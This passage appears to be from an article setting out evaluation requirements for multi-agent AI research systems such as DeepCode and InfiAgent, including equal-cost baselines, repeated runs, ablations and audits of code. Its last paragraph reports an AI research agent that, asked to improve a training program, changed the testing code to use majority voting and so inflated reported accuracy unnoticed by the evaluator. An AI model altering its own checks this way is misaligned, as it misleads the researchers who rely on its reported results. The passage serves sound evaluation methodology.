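1. **The same model alone, at equal cost.** The single agent should have the same tools, including the ability to run code and keep notes. The report should give the cost of both setups.
2. **Repeated runs of both setups.** On one paper, DeepCode's three runs scored 85, 67 and 72, so a single run per setup can easily mislead.
3. **Results with one tier removed at a time.** For InfiAgent, one version could send the requirements straight to the code builder, without the project planner. Another could leave out the judge agent. Each version should be free to spend the money it saves on more work by the remaining agents.
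4. **Checks of the code as well as the paper.** In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a model looking for flaws in AI-run research was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Datasets and trained models should be available too, because audits like the one by Shen and colleagues depend on them.

The Agentic Scientist's runs show why the last check matters. The agent had to improve a training program, but in two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, it also changed how the program tested the trained model. One change let the trained model answer each question several times and take a vote, the technique that beat InfiAgent on its own benchmarks. Reported accuracy rose although the training had not improved. Neither the evaluator nor the rubrics caught this, and Lange and colleagues found it only when they audited the runs by hand.
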